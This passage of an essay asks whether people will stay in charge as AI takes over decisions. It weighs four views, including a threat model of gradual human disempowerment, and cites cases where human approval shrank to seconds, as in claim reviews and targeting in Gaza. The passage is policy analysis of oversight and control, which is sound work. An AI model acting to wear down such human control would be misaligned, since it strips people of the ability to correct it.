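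The statement isn't a treaty and has no way to verify compliance. Two years later, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments find it easy to disavow the idea of an algorithm launching nuclear weapons, but have not formally committed to renouncing it.

### Four views of who will stay in charge

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI. They distinguish what AI can do from how widely organisations use it, and argue that use spreads only as fast as people and institutions can adapt, which takes decades, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. Factories also took decades to benefit from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers. As AI takes over more execution, Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling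 it to become a growing share of human work. They have in mind audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and tight limits on what a system may access, which are closer to the chief executive's rules than to having a person approve every step.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, lists "constraints from humans" among the factors that would limit even a very capable AI. These include the legal requirements for clinical trials, people's reluctance to change their habits, and the behaviour of governments. He thinks AI will find ways around many such limits over time, though some will never disappear. He predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years.

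His example of clinical trials shows how a constraint can weaken while the same person stays in charge. Trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work, so regulators need a lot of data to see any benefit. A drug with a large, obvious effect would get through faster even if the same officials had to approve it. Better AI can thus shorten the wait for a decision by producing better proposals, which in the chief executive's day means cutting the 20 minutes.

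Paul Cheek, a senior lecturer at MIT's business school, treats the human constraint mainly as a mistake that firms can correct. In *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*, an excerpt from a book published in 2026, he argues that the companies most likely to fall behind are those that keep people in decisions a machine could already have made. A car with automatic braking can react to a hazard before the driver notices it, and people would die if it waited for the driver. Cheek sees a similar delay when companies hold meetings and seek consensus on pricing, supply routing or customer support. He says firms built their hierarchies to get around the limits of human communication, and that those hierarchies now slow them down.

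Cheek wants people to keep decisions that require human abilities and could do serious harm if delegated, and he calls the logic of automation terrifying in the case of nuclear weapons. He also warns of a "reliability tax": when a firm first uses an agent, checking its output can take longer than doing the work. But the excerpt doesn't compare firms that delegated more with firms that delegated less. Its examples also favour his argument, because everybody agrees on the purpose of braking, and better judgment was the only reason to leave that decision with the driver. The other three reasons also apply to decisions such as whether to buy a supplier or close a factory.

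Jan Kulveit and colleagues fear the process that Cheek recommends. Their paper *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how people could lose control of society without any AI seizing it:

1. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI that can do this work more cheaply makes them need people less.
3. An organisation that keeps people in its decisions becomes slower or more expensive than its rivals, so it either removes them or loses.
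4. Institutions then have less reason to respond to what people want, and people have less power to correct them.

Kulveit and colleagues add that the economy, the state and culture influence one another. For instance, companies that no longer depend on workers can lobby for laws that suit their use of machines. If people were losing influence in all three areas, they would find it harder to resist through any one of them. People could lose influence even if no law changed, because boards could still consist of natural persons after losing control of their companies.

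All four views depend on the third step, that rivals who delegate more usually win. If they do, the slow adaptation that Narayanan and Kapoor describe will apply only to organisations that are being displaced. If they don't, Cheek's warning doesn't hold and nothing drives the process that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

### When delegating more would win

Suppose the chief executive has people examine all 200 decisions. She can do 15 herself and needs 13 deputies for the rest. If each deputy works as she does and costs $2,000 a day, the deputies cost $26,000 a day. Suppose also that $B$ is $10,000. When the AI matches her choice 90% of the time, the deputies prevent 18.5 bad decisions a day, saving $185,000, and a rival that skipped these checks would fall behind. When the AI matches her choice 99% of the time, they prevent 1.85 bad decisions a day, saving $18,500, and the rival would gain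 $7,500 a day.

Checking can therefore help a firm compete at first and hurt it later, even if the law and the firms stay the same. Competitive pressure also depends on who bears the cost of mistakes. If customers or the public bear most of it, the rival may stop checking when the AI is still wrong 10% of the time. Liability law can prevent this by making the firm pay for those mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that executives are willing to delegate decisions to AI, but there is much less evidence that they have done so. In a survey of 300 American executives published by the software company SAP in March 2025, 44% said they would override a decision they had already planned because of advice from AI, and 38% said they would trust AI to make business decisions for them. SAP sells such systems, but if the answers are honest, AI already has some authority over decisions that executives formally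 make themselves.

### Software

Delegation to AI will probably become standard first in software, where tests are quick, firms can undo many mistakes, and few laws require a person to approve a change. Agents already control the details. Anthropic's engineers can read only a small part of what their agents write, so nobody at the company can have real authority over most of it. But Claude Code's users still make most of the decisions about what to do.

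It isn't clear that firms that delegate more to AI have moved faster than others. Anthropic delegates a lot and has probably sped up, but it also hired quickly and had early access to its own models. The teams in the Faros data submitted more code changes but delivered no more software. A good test would compare similar firms that differ in how much they let agents release without human approval, but nobody seems to have published one.

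### Medicine

A hospital usually can't gain an advantage by doing without doctors, because the law reserves most diagnoses and prescriptions for people with a licence. Competitive pressure instead shortens the time doctors spend on each approval. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, with the help of a program that flagged mismatches between tests and diagnoses. Cigna disputed the account. The program was much simpler than today's AI, but if the report is right, doctors kept the formal authority to decide claims while leaving nearly all of the actual decision-making to the program.

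Regulators have also begun to remove the doctor from some decisions. In January 2026 Utah started a small pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews certain routine prescriptions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, after which the system can renew prescriptions in that class without individual review. This is a sensible way to find out how far to trust a system, but 250 cases can't rule out rare errors. Even if the doctors found no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2%.

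Medicine has so far moved more as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect than as Kulveit and colleagues fear, because a company that wants to get ahead of its rivals by delegating more to AI must first persuade a regulator. The same is true of self-driving taxis. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, did not gain by moving faster than regulators would tolerate. It lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding the service a year later.

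### Government

Competition should push officials less than executives to delegate decisions to AI, because a ministry that decides slowly doesn't lose its customers to a faster one. Some officials have delegated anyway, at least in name. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister in charge of public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. The decree behind the appointment made Rama responsible for the system, so formal authority stayed with a person. How much real authority moved depends on whether officials ever reject what Diella recommends. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, went less far, saying in August 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion.

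Governments compete for companies. Delaware earns a large part of its revenue from the businesses that register there, so if another state let AI agents found and run companies, and founders liked it, Delaware would have a reason to follow. In this way, competition between firms could influence the laws meant to limit it, although nothing shows that Delaware created its sandbox to compete for companies.

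### War

The argument from competition seems strongest in war, where the slower side can lose everything. There, $T$ in the condition for approving without a check can be a few seconds. For decades, warships have carried guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because no officer could approve each shot in time.

Even when decisions allow more time, the pressure may make people less careful. The magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that Israeli intelligence officers had spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed in Gaza by an AI system called Lavender, often only to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied this and said its analysts had to examine targets independently. If the report is accurate, a person approved every strike but had little effect on which ones took place.

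Perry World House, however, argues that armed forces as a whole gain more from fitting a technology into their training, doctrine and routines than from inventing it, and that they absorb AI slowly. A country that let AI make more decisions might therefore gain little until the rest of its forces could use those decisions. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but it is the judgment of researchers, not the result of a measured comparison of armies.

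The two leading AI powers have also said that they will keep people involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, covers an agreement between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in November 2026. According to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, they agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved", and this has nothing to do with competition over AI. The agreement goes beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, neither government has explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). As Bessent words it, the agreement would allow an officer to spend only 20 seconds on a target.

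Across the four sectors, organisations have more often cut the time a person spends on each approval than removed the person. Kulveit and colleagues would expect this, because laws and customs protect the approver's position but seldom the time needed to use it. There is little direct evidence for or against their larger prediction that those who delegate most will drive out the rest. Agents have been capable enough to test it for only a year or two.

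### Whether people should remain the constraint

People often confuse the claim that leaders will keep setting the pace with the claim that they should. Narayanan and Kapoor make both claims. Kulveit and colleagues think people should keep control but expect them to lose it unless societies act. Cheek expects many firms to keep people in routine decisions and do worse as a result. Amodei thinks some human constraints are harmful and others deserve respect, but his forecast that AI will work around many of them doesn't depend on which are which.

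Whether a constraint will last is a different question from whether it should. A patient can wait three days for a signature on a prescription that no doctor would refuse, even though the delay protects nobody. Constraints worth keeping can also disappear, as may have happened to the careful study of targets in Gaza. So evidence that firms gain by removing people doesn't show that they should, and a good moral argument for human control doesn't make that control likely to last.

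The four reasons differ in how well they support the claim that leaders should keep control. Better judgment and private information justify a leader's control only as long as she has them. Once an AI has all her information and makes better decisions, keeping her involved on those grounds makes the results worse. Liability justifies keeping a person who can answer for mistakes only if that person could have prevented them. Blaming a director for the 185 decisions she had no time to read would punish her without improving the next decision.

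The case for leaving decisions to humans is strongest when those decisions express what people want. But this supports leaving them to owners, patients and voters, and doesn't automatically extend to whoever is in charge. A chief executive who overrules an AI agent may be following her own wishes against those of the shareholders. An AI that consulted 10,000 residents about a new road might represent them better than a mayor who consulted none, provided the residents could still reject the result.

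For people to keep real authority, their time to make decisions has to be protected as well as their right to make them. A law could limit how many decisions one person may approve in a day, or require an organisation to show how often its approvers refuse. Under such a limit, 200 decisions a day at 20 minutes each would need 14 people. A single firm that accepted the limit might lose to rivals that didn't, at least once its AI was right 99% of the time, but a limit on all firms wouldn't put any of them at a disadvantage. Similarly, the leaders of the United States and China can promise to keep people in control of nuclear weapons because neither has to fall behind if both keep the promise.
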